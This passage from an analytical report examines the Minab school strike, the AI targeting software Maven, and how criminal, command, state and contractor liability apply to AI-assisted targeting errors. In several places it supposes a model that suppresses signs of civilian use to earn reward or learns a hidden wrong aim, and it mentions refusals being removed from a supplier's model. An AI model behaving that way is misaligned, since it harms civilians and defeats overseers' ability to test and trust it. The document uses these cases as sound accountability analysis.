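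The mission also judged that the United States had acted recklessly and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". These conclusions about blame are compatible with either press account, because planners could have been reckless in trusting an old database, software or both. The sources Hossain listed do not include American targeting records, and without them the mission could say little about what Maven displayed or what reviewers did with it.

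The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News. The department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither response included another explanation for the strike.

### The unpublished American inquiry

President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school, although some DoD personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Hegseth announced an investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called the inquiry complex and promised to publish its findings. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, he later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which is not an admission that American missiles hit the school.

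In July CNN reported that DoD had delayed the intelligence review that would usually follow such an incident, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News's summary of the same CNN report says instead that nobody had ordered the review. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and blocked others from looking into it. The Intercept reports that the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center were also kept from investigating. If these accounts are right, the command that carried out the strike controlled access to the evidence about it. Its findings could still be correct, but outsiders would have good reason to want the underlying records.

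Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. A week after the elections, the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee instead of debating them (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*). One complaint in the resolution was that Hegseth had moved to repeal civilian-protection requirements before the strike.

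As of early December 2026, DoD was not known to have released its report publicly. Nine months is not unusually long for such an inquiry, since the British findings on the Tornado took about 14. But officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, so the difficulty of the investigation does not seem to explain the remaining delay.

### Classifying Minab, and the tests that might have helped

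Wrong input data is the best-supported cause of the Minab strike. The database listed a school as a military building, so the strike could have happened even if every later step worked as designed. Unreliability may have contributed if Maven was supposed to detect inconsistent intelligence and failed to, but Palantir denies that Maven was meant to do this. No public evidence suggests that Iran or anyone else tampered with the data.

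No public evidence suggests misalignment either. Minab would be a case of misalignment if, for instance, a model had suppressed signs of civilian use because its training rewarded producing many targets. Investigators could test for this by rerunning the target's file through the February version of Maven with a correct database entry. If the software then flagged or dropped the school, the data caused the error. If it still presented the building as a sound target, investigators would have to ask whether the model was unreliable or misaligned. DoD has not said whether it ran such a test or kept that version of the software.

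Testing only Maven's models would probably not have prevented the strike. If testers had checked the models' output against the intelligence database, the school would have counted as a correct target, so they would have had to test the database too. Suppose that 1% of the entries on the target list were out of date. Checking 299 random entries against recent images would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At an hour per entry, one person could have done this in less than eight weeks. The sample probably would not have included the Minab school, but finding a single outdated entry could have prompted a wider search before the war.

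Testers could also have checked whether corrections reached the target list. An analyst would record that a building on the list had become a school, and a week later testers would check whether the list had changed. This test needs no AI expertise, and it would have revealed the gap through which the correction was lost in 2019. Testers could also have planted an outdated entry in an exercise run at the pace of a war's first day, to see whether reviewers could catch it.

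DoD has not disclosed who nominated the school, whether Maven ranked it or prepared its file, or whether a language model summarised the intelligence about it. The public also does not know how long the reviewers spent on it, how old their images were, or who gave the final approval. An inquiry into the nomination system would need the records that answer these questions. If Central Command saved them, its investigators could settle most of the dispute about AI's role. Otherwise, even a published report may leave the dispute open.

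### What Central Command changed

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the report. It made dozens of changes to Maven with DoD's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

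Adding public information may be the most valuable of these changes, because it gives reviewers a source independent of the old database. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database, so a wrong entry it flags could reappear in another operation unless a person fixes it. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence could still cause deadly errors.

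No published figures show how well the new checks work. Central Command could run them on the February target list to see whether they flag the school, but passing would show little because engineers designed the changes with the school in mind. The engineers need to try the checks on other buildings whose use has changed, and to count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the up-to-date ones. Analysts would then have about 59 targets to investigate before the strikes, and the tenth outdated target would reach the commander without a warning.

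## Responsibility of commanders, operators and officials

Finding the cause of a failure does not settle who deserves blame. Suppose the target-nomination system proposes a clinic as a target, an analyst approves it after a glance, a commander orders the strike, and patients die. An inquiry might explain every step and still find nobody it would be fair to punish.

It is usually fair to blame people for a harm only if they had some control over what happened, knew or should have known the relevant facts, and were at fault because they intended the harm, took an unjustified risk or were careless. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one appears to meet these conditions.

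### The argument that learning machines leave a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term in an argument about machines that learn. Matthias assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers this control to the operator through a manual that explains what the machine will do. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

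Matthias argues that no manual can do this for a learning machine. The developers of a neural network cannot inspect what it has learned, and if it keeps learning in use, its surroundings also shape its behaviour. Some machines also work too fast, or with too much information, for anyone to supervise them. If neither the developer nor the operator can predict or control the machine, it would be unjust to blame either. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with this gap in responsibility.

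This argument applies only partly to the nomination system, because the system's model does not learn in use and an analyst checks each nomination. But Matthias anticipated the weakness of human checks. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, and points out that nobody would need the program if an expert could verify every diagnosis. An army that buys targeting software because it has too few analysts is in a similar position.

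Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons and reached a stronger conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, since anything less treats the enemy "like vermin". He then rules out each candidate:

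- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong target, and they could not have predicted the choices of a truly autonomous machine anyway.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target. Punishing the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.
- The machine cannot answer for the deaths because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.

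Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be blamed for them.

Sparrow does not extend the full argument to existing weapons. He accepts that a commander remains responsible for a weapon that sometimes misses, as with artillery, and that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for a time. But he sees a version of it in decision-support software. If a pilot fires at an aircraft that the software has wrongly marked as hostile, Sparrow doubts that the pilot is fully to blame.

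### Replies to the argument

The simplest view is that whoever uses a system knowing it can fail is responsible when it does. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a CSIS panel in 2026 that the blame will in the end fall on a commander, and not on the software or the people who wrote it, according to Air Force Times. Sparrow partly supports this view, accepting that a manufacturer who discloses a limitation passes responsibility to the user. A commander who cannot control each target nomination can still decide where the system operates, how many targets it proposes and how long analysts have to check them. The argument is weaker if the model has learned a wrong aim that no test revealed, because the commander then had no specific danger to weigh.

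Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give bereaved families someone to hold to account and the official a reason to demand good tests. But a criminal court would still need proof of the official's own fault, so the arrangement could justify dismissing the official but not imprisoning them.

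Several people can also share responsibility. The analyst who skipped a check, the commander who set the pace and the official who dropped a test can each answer for their own mistake. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, warns in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that responsibility may instead become so diffuse that it disappears. Bo cites Hathaway and Khan's account of how this already happens. The person who prepares the target feels pushed by the commander, the commander trusts the intelligence, and everyone can conclude that someone else was to blame.

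Kevin Jon Heller denies that AI creates a special problem. Soldiers already kill civilians through honest mistakes, and reliable missiles occasionally malfunction, without anyone committing a crime. He thinks the accountability gap matters only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with human soldiers, and more accurate targeting could make it smaller. In her reply, Bo argues that this comparison requires statistics on human error, and that errors now arise from people and machines together. She also rejects today's lack of accountability as the standard. Heller is right that unpunished accidents are nothing new, but a fault in a model can recur at every headquarters that uses it.

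*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent idea of autonomous weapons. For his argument to work, Sparrow's aircraft must make real decisions without being answerable for them. If it only does what people built and ordered it to do, those people remain responsible. This objection is strong against his imagined aircraft, but it does not settle which of those people is at fault when a model fails in a way none of them foresaw.

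### When blame falls on the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also tolerated a faulty pipe for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the public focused on the operators and overlooked the people who designed and managed the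 plant.

In the nomination system, the analyst is the person most likely to be blamed for a failure they had limited control over. The log would record that the analyst approved the clinic as a target, but it might not record who allotted 86 seconds to each target.

### What prosecutors must prove for a war crime

In international criminal law, guilt depends largely on what the accused knew and wanted. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must normally prove both intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, they must show that the accused directed an attack, knew that the victims were civilians and meant to target them.

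Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023) notes that ICC judges have read the knowledge test as requiring near certainty. A person who foresees that civilians might die and goes ahead anyway does not meet that standard. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed this reading in *Katanga*.

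A mistake of fact can therefore clear the analyst, because someone who honestly believed the clinic was a barracks did not intend to attack civilians. Coco explains that the belief doesn't have to be reasonable, although judges may doubt that an absurd belief was honest.

Additional Protocol I sets a lower bar. It prohibits "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the Red Cross commentary interprets the word to include recklessness, which it defines as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach. Ordinary negligence is not enough. An analyst who noticed what looked like a red crescent on the roof and approved the target anyway could be guilty under this standard, but probably not under the Rome Statute.

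Coco adds that automation bias can defeat even a charge of recklessness, which requires a person to consciously accept a risk. An analyst who trusts the software completely may never notice the risk, so the law gives the most protection to analysts who rely most on the software.

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identifies two more obstacles. People who supervise AI often go wrong by failing to act, for example by not stopping an attack, and scholars disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers crimes by omission. The treaties also lack a specific crime for attacks that fail to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, although Bo thinks this is the violation autonomous weapons are most likely to cause. International courts have sometimes prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians.

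### Command responsibility

A commander who honestly shares the analyst's mistake has the same defence. But commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains that the commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, known or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For knowledge, Article 28 requires only that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes, so a careless commander can be guilty.

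Spadaro argues that this would rarely close the gap, because the subordinate must be a person who has committed a complete crime. Software can't form an intent, so the nomination system committed no crime when it proposed the clinic. If the analyst made an honest mistake, the analyst committed no crime either, and there is none for which the commander can be held responsible. Buchan and Tsagourias would count a prohibited act as a crime even if no one was to blame for it, but Coco finds no support for this in practice or case law.

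Command responsibility would apply if an analyst knowingly approved clinics as targets and the commander ignored signs of this. Spadaro also considers the doctrine useful before anything goes wrong, as a guide to how commanders must supervise the people who use AI.

### Dereliction of duty, and who is bound by what

Dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, does not require intent to harm. Service members are guilty if they wilfully or negligently fail to perform a duty that they knew about or should have known about. Prosecutors must identify the duty, which may come from a regulation, an order or custom. The maximum for neglect is three months' confinement, or 18 months if it results in death or grievous injury. Ineptitude is a defence, which could protect an analyst with no training in spotting the model's errors. Commanders can also reprimand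 people or remove them from their posts without a trial.

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but customary law, which binds all states, also prohibits attacks on civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes serious violations as war crimes if committed deliberately or recklessly.

| Source of law | Who is bound | Least fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute | Nationals of member states, and anyone who commits a crime on a member's territory | Intent and knowledge; for commanders, "should have known" of subordinates' crimes |
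| Additional Protocol I | States that have ratified it, such as Britain and Germany, which must prosecute grave breaches | Recklessness, on the Red Cross reading |
| Customary law of war | All states and their forces | Recklessness, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Uniform Code of Military Justice | US service members, but not normally civilian officials | Neglect, for dereliction of duty |

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. The court could take up the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

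### Four people and one clinic

The table applies these standards to the strike on the clinic, as if all of them were in force.

| Person | Intent, under the Rome Statute | Recklessness, under Protocol I | Dereliction, under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who approved the target | Only if the analyst knew it was a clinic | If the analyst saw signs of a clinic and approved it anyway | If the analyst skipped a required check despite having time for it |
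| Commander who ordered the strike | Only with the same knowledge, or if the analyst committed a crime that the commander should have known about | If the commander knew that checks near clinics were failing and struck without another safeguard | If the commander neglected a duty to verify targets or supervise analysts |
| Official who waived the test near clinics | Very unlikely | Unlikely, because the official took no part in a particular attack | If the official is in the military and had no authority to waive the test |
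| Official who accepted the residual risk | Unlikely | Arguable if the official knew that the risk was high and had no good reason to take it | If the official is in the military and signed without the required evidence |

The analyst's guilt depends heavily on how much time they had. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the analyst had 86 seconds, they could not have fulfilled a duty to check properly. These figures are also evidence against whoever set the pace.

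Suppose the waived test consisted of the 598 cases near protected sites and would have revealed the fault. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, points out that a war crime requires a link to a particular conflict, and that programmers usually work in peacetime without such a link. The same is true of many test officials. Gaeta raises the possibility that the Article 36 duty to review new weapons could bind individuals as well as states, so a reviewer who seriously neglected it might be liable, but leaves the idea for others to explore.

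US law might not hold this official liable either. The Barrier Removal Board can lawfully waive tests that only policy requires, which removes the duty to run them. An official who uses such a waiver may therefore be less likely to face a dereliction charge, even though skipping the test may make an accident more likely.

Gaeta maintains that the user of an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, even if the weapon hits something the user did not intend. So users cannot avoid blame by arguing that the machine carried out the attack. Their responsibility depends on their state of mind, which test results can help to establish.

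### Whether a known error rate makes deployment reckless

The official who accepts the residual risk may never see a target but knows the statistics. In the running example, 20 headquarters would together make about seven strikes a year on protected sites, so the chance of at least one such strike in a year is above 99.9%.

A prosecutor could argue that the official was practically certain that a protected site would be hit, which may amount to intent even under the Rome Statute. The defence would reply that the crime is directing a particular attack at civilians, and the official did not know that any particular clinic would be hit. By the prosecutor's reasoning, anyone who plans a long air campaign would be a war criminal, because every planner knows that some bombs will hit the wrong building. Judges would probably accept this defence, but the question is untested. Bo found in 2025 that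 no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI targeting system.

Recklessness is harder to rule out. Taken literally, the Red Cross definition would cover almost every commander, since all of them accept that errors may happen. Criminal law often limits recklessness to unjustified risks, so a court would have to compare the system with the alternatives. Using the system could be the more careful choice if analysts working without it would hit twice as many clinics, but the same error rate is much harder to defend if they would hit half as many.

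Real figures for such a comparison are rare. Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. This measures the accuracy of labels rather than strikes, and analysts can correct a wrong label, so the figures do not show that using Maven is reckless. But a commander who knew that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in bad weather, and still struck an unchecked target in a snowstorm, could hardly claim to be surprised by a mistake.

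A 97% success rate does not guarantee that a machine will work in a given case, and Matthias argues from this that statistics cannot settle responsibility. But people can be at fault for taking a risk without knowing when the harm will come. It is harder to decide how much risk is too much. Bo asks whether a weapon becomes indiscriminate at an error rate of 50% or 70%, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable.

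Bo has long argued that the crime of attacking civilians should cover some risk-taking. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021) summarises her case that recklessness better describes someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But Bo concludes that even this standard would often fail in human-machine teams, because the software changes what operators notice and understand. In her 2025 article, she expects courts to focus increasingly on whether users could foresee and understand the risk.

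Test results help establish whether a commander foresaw the danger. A commander who uses a system near clinics with no extra check, after a report recorded 1 error in 200 cases there, foresaw it. The commander did not foresee it if the report recorded no errors in 598 cases and the model failed because it had learned an aim that nobody thought to test for. On the best reading of the arguments, fielding a system with a measured error rate is not reckless in itself, but becomes so when people know the rate for the conditions they face, could reduce it, and have no good reason not to.

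A knowledge standard creates a bad incentive, because an official who never orders a test is safer from liability than one who reads the results and approves the system. McFarland proposes that courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Coco notes that no ICC judgment has adopted this. A negligence standard would remove much of the incentive, since it covers what an official should have found out.

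In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can also help to prove intent or recklessness. She thought the failures at Minab were so apparent that the people responsible could hardly deny having accepted the risk. Her argument would be strong against anyone who saw the school's playground in a recent image, but it is weaker against planners who never received the correction that an analyst had recorded in 2019. That detail became public only after Bo wrote.

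### How the United States assigned blame for Kunduz and Kabul

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. According to findings Central Command released in April 2016, they had taken off early without a full briefing or a list of protected sites. After they moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the targeting system directed them to an open field, so they picked a nearby building that seemed to match a verbal description of the target. When they returned to their original orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. They sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody realised the site was on the no-strike list.

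The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. None faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said that the mistakes were unintentional and that the term "war crime" is normally reserved for intentional acts. That use of the term is close to the Rome Statute's standard, but his explanation does not address whether anyone had been reckless.

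On August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, believing the driver was planning a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but that nobody had broken the law. He left any discipline to commanders. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior commanders to punish nobody, and DoD's spokesman attributed the strike to a breakdown in process, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

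Afghanistan was a member of the ICC at the time of both strikes, so the court could in theory have examined them. But in 2021 its prosecutor decided to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State.

The main difference between the two cases seems to be that the Kunduz investigators could identify rules that people had broken. If so, written duties will matter a great deal when AI is involved. An analyst who skips a required check may face discipline, but if no rule requires the check, DoD may again blame the process. Neither case fits Elish's pattern well, since the military disciplined people as senior as a general after Kunduz and nobody after Kabul. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the US military is more likely to punish people lightly or not at all than to punish an operator severely.

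### Proposals for closing the gap

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want DoD to name one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement in which AI generates or recommends targets. This would make it harder to shift blame. But if the named person is the analyst, the rule creates a moral crumple zone, in which the analyst takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A commander responsible for all 340 targets in a day would have about four minutes for each, even without sleep. The named person therefore needs the power to slow the pace, add staff and stop the system.

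A signed risk acceptance covers the earlier decision to field the system. It is most useful as evidence, so it should state the measured error rates, the tests the programme skipped and the safeguards the official turned down. Its weakness is the lack of consequences for the official, since a civilian is normally outside military law and may have left the job by the time of the accident.

Many governments and campaigners call for "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase with no agreed definition. Coco warns that human involvement is not always an effective safeguard, and argues that people should be held accountable for errors when they had the tools to exercise control. Testers could measure whether people had those tools. For the nomination system, control might mean that analysts have ten minutes for each target and a source independent of the model, can reject a target without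 penalty, and catch at least 90% of planted errors. If a unit falls below that standard, the software is in effect choosing the targets, and a commander who keeps using it should be held accountable for doing so.

Other proposals would change the criminal law. Jens David Ohlin, a legal scholar, has suggested a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Coco raises the possibility of an offence based on negligence, or one that requires no proof of fault, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. The threat of prosecution may not make operators more careful. Some early studies suggested that people show less automation bias when they are accountable for their decisions, but later reviews disagree. An offence without fault would also bring back Sparrow's objection, because it could punish people for failures they could not have prevented.

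A more modest measure, which Coco also mentions, is to require operators to explain why they approved a target. An analyst could note which images and reports support the nomination and how old they are. This would slow the work down, but after a strike on a clinic it would help investigators determine whether the analyst had checked and been deceived or had not checked.

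## Liability of states and contractors

If a target-nomination system's mistake leads to a strike on a clinic, a court may find that nobody in the chain of command committed a crime. The patients' families could still seek compensation from the state that carried out the strike or the company that supplied the model. The case against the state is simpler in principle because it doesn't depend on what any one person knew, but few courts can make a state pay for what it does in war.

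### What a state owes for an unlawful strike

International law treats everything a state's armed forces do in their official capacity as an act of the state, even when they disobey orders. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes a warring state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Because software is a tool those persons use, a state cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the model selected the target or that a supplier trained it badly.

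The state owes something only if the act broke one of its obligations. It must then make full reparation, which can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. But the law of war does not forbid every strike that kills civilians. It requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a strike can go wrong after they have done so.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the ban on attacking civilians when its forces honestly mistake a clinic for a barracks. Many who accept this excuse require the mistake to be reasonable, which is stricter than the defence open to an individual under the Rome Statute. Test results would be important evidence of whether the mistake was reasonable. A state could hardly call it reasonable if its own exercises had shown that reviewers never notice outdated database entries. If the system had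 passed 598 test cases near protected sites and then failed because it pursued a wrong goal that nobody had thought to test for, the state would have a good defence and the victims' families might have no claim.

The families would also need a forum. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if both have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and in 2018 announced its withdrawal from a 1955 treaty that had given Iran a way to bring some disputes to the court. National courts are rarely an alternative, because states are usually immune from suit in each other's courts. The International Court upheld that immunity in 2012, even for war crimes that German forces committed in the Second World War.

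States often pay voluntarily, without admitting liability. After the strike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the US military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. In 1996, the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. It agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. Voluntary payments can reach families quickly and without a trial, but the state that caused the harm decides whether to pay and how much, and it does not have to explain what went wrong.

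### Paying without proof of fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the state should be liable when this happens. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, unlike a crime, which the state punishes. In a second article with the same title, published in 2022, Crootof extended the idea to other weapons and to lawful acts, so that states would pay for the civilian harm they cause in war even when they broke no law.

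Strict state liability would suit military AI well, because victims' families would have to show only that the state's attack caused the harm. They would not have to find out whether the model was misaligned, unreliable, misinformed or sabotaged, so compensation would not have to wait for an inquiry into why the AI failed.

Liability could also give armed forces a financial reason to test. In the running example, 20 headquarters together make about seven strikes a year on protected sites. If each strike kills ten people, the state would pay $420,000 a year at $6,000 a death, or $21 million at $300,000 a death. A test programme that halved the error rate would save $210,000 a year at the lower rate of compensation and $10.5 million at the higher. If the programme cost $2 million a year, it would pay for itself only at the higher rate.

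These sums also show a weakness in the proposal. If the payments are low, a rich state may treat civilian deaths as an affordable cost, so payment would have to supplement criminal law, not replace it. The larger obstacle is political, because states would have to agree to a new liability and to someone who could enforce it, and those that carry out the most strikes would have the most to lose.

### Why suits against the US government usually fail

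Sovereign immunity bars lawsuits against the United States unless it consents. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows many claims over negligence by federal employees, but several exceptions exclude most military cases.

The first exception covers discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve a choice of policy. A decision to field the nomination system despite a known error rate would probably qualify. Skipping a test required by a binding regulation would not, because the official had no choice to make. If the Barrier Removal Board waives the requirement, the official has a choice again, and the government is probably immune.

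The second exception bars claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. Another bars any claim for an injury suffered in a foreign country, even if officials made the negligent decision in the United States. A family in Minab, for example, could not avoid this exception by suing over a test that officials in Washington had cancelled. The claims that remain are mainly for accidents in the United States, such as a drone crashing into a house during a training flight.

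American service members face another barrier because the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that they cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. If a faulty model directed fire at an American unit, the wounded and the families of the dead could claim military benefits but could not sue DoD for negligence, so they would have to seek damages from the supplier.

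### The contractor defence and a model that learned its behaviour

A supplier does not automatically share the government's immunity, but it may have its own defence. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), brought by the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. The Supreme Court reasoned that state law should not hold a company liable for building what the government had ordered.

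The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates the defence's three conditions. The government must have approved precise specifications, the product must have matched them, and the supplier must have disclosed the dangers of following them.

The defence generally fails if the product was a stock model or if the specifications did not mention the defect. In the Court's example, the government specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it. The manufacturer can then satisfy both the contract and a state's safety law, so the contract does not excuse breaking that law.

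Most AI models resemble the air conditioner more than the helicopter. The specification for the nomination system sets the share of targets it must find and the errors it may make, but not how the model should recognise a launcher, because nobody could write that down. If the model has learned to give clear pictures more weight than recent ones, DoD did not approve that weighting. No American court is known to have applied *Boyle* to such a case, so the outcomes in the table are predictions.

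| Source of the harm | Did DoD approve it? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A standard commercial model learned a wrong aim in the supplier's own training | No | No defence |
| DoD ordered the supplier to remove a type of refusal, and the model then helped to target a clinic | Yes | A defence, if the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about |
| DoD approved a detailed scoring rule for training, which taught the model to prefer clear pictures | It approved the rule but not the behaviour | Uncertain |

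The third case is the hardest. The supplier could argue that the scoring rule was the specification and that it followed the rule exactly. The victims could reply that DoD approved a method of training and relied on the supplier to know what the method would produce. A court would probably look at how closely DoD's engineers examined the rule, since lower courts have generally refused to count approval given without substantive review.

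Whether the system met its specification is partly a statistical question. If the specification allows a protected-site error rate of 1 in 10,000, a single error does not show a breach. Two within 30 days would be better evidence, because a system that met the limit would make that many errors in only about 4% of months. But victims could make this argument only if they obtained the records, which DoD would hold and might classify.

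The duty to warn covers dangers the supplier knows about, so it rewards a company for disclosing bad test results but has little effect on one that never ran the test. Developers' system cards might count as warnings, although a remark that a model sometimes overstates its authority may be too vague to warn a buyer about targeting.

### What *Hencely* changed

In 2016 a Taliban operative set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where he worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a company that ran services at the base. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. The company had left the man unsupervised and let him check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

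Lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combatant activities in wartime, even though Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the Army's instructions. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that the combatant-activities exception protects the government's decisions but does not shield a contractor from liability for conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the ruling replaced a categorical rule with an inquiry into each contractor's conduct.

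After *Hencely*, a war zone no longer guarantees an AI supplier protection from liability. The ruling casts doubt on a federal appeals court's 1992 dismissal of a suit that families of the passengers on Flight 655 had brought against the makers of the Aegis combat system. The court dismissed the suit largely because the harm arose from combat. A court would now have to ask whether the alleged defect was the military's own decision.

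A suit over the clinic would still be difficult. The wrong aim came from the supplier's training, but an analyst approved the target and a commander ordered the strike. The supplier would argue that those decisions caused the deaths. Justice Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor was likely to blame the military in this way, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. In a case about targeting software, the government could refuse to release secret evidence, which might end the suit.

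*Hencely* is also narrower than it may look. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that the question before the Court concerned conduct that breached a contract and violated military orders. The Court did not decide that Fluor was liable, and it left *Boyle* in place. A supplier whose model met every written requirement but had learned a wrong aim falls between *Boyle* and *Hencely*, because the supplier disobeyed no order but nobody authorised the aim.

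### How contracts divide the risk

The contract determines much of what a court would ask about, including what DoD specified and what the supplier disclosed. Five terms matter most.

| Term | What it settles | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | DoD decides which lawful missions the model serves | Whether the model is good enough for them |
| Usage policy | Which uses the supplier forbids | How the supplier would detect a breach on a classified network |
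| Warranty | What the supplier promises about quality | How the model behaves in conditions nobody described |
| Indemnity | Who pays if a victim sues | Whether the party that could prevent the fault has a reason to |
| Access to test data | What DoD may inspect | Faults for which the supplier never tested |

An "any lawful use" clause can weaken a warranty. Under the standard federal clause for commercial products, the seller warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. A contract that permits every lawful use may describe no particular purpose, which would make it hard for DoD to show that a model was unfit for targeting. The standard clause also normally exempts the seller from paying the government for the wider consequences of a defect. DoD can negotiate different terms, and it needs to attach the specification to the contract if it wants a remedy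 when the model violates that specification.

Federal law generally stops officials from promising to cover a supplier's losses without limit, but a 1958 law lets DoD indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Indemnity could ensure that victims are paid, but a fully covered supplier would have less reason to look for faults. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors were expected to reconsider their risks and prices after *Hencely*. DoD may therefore pay for some of the liability through higher prices, even without an indemnity.

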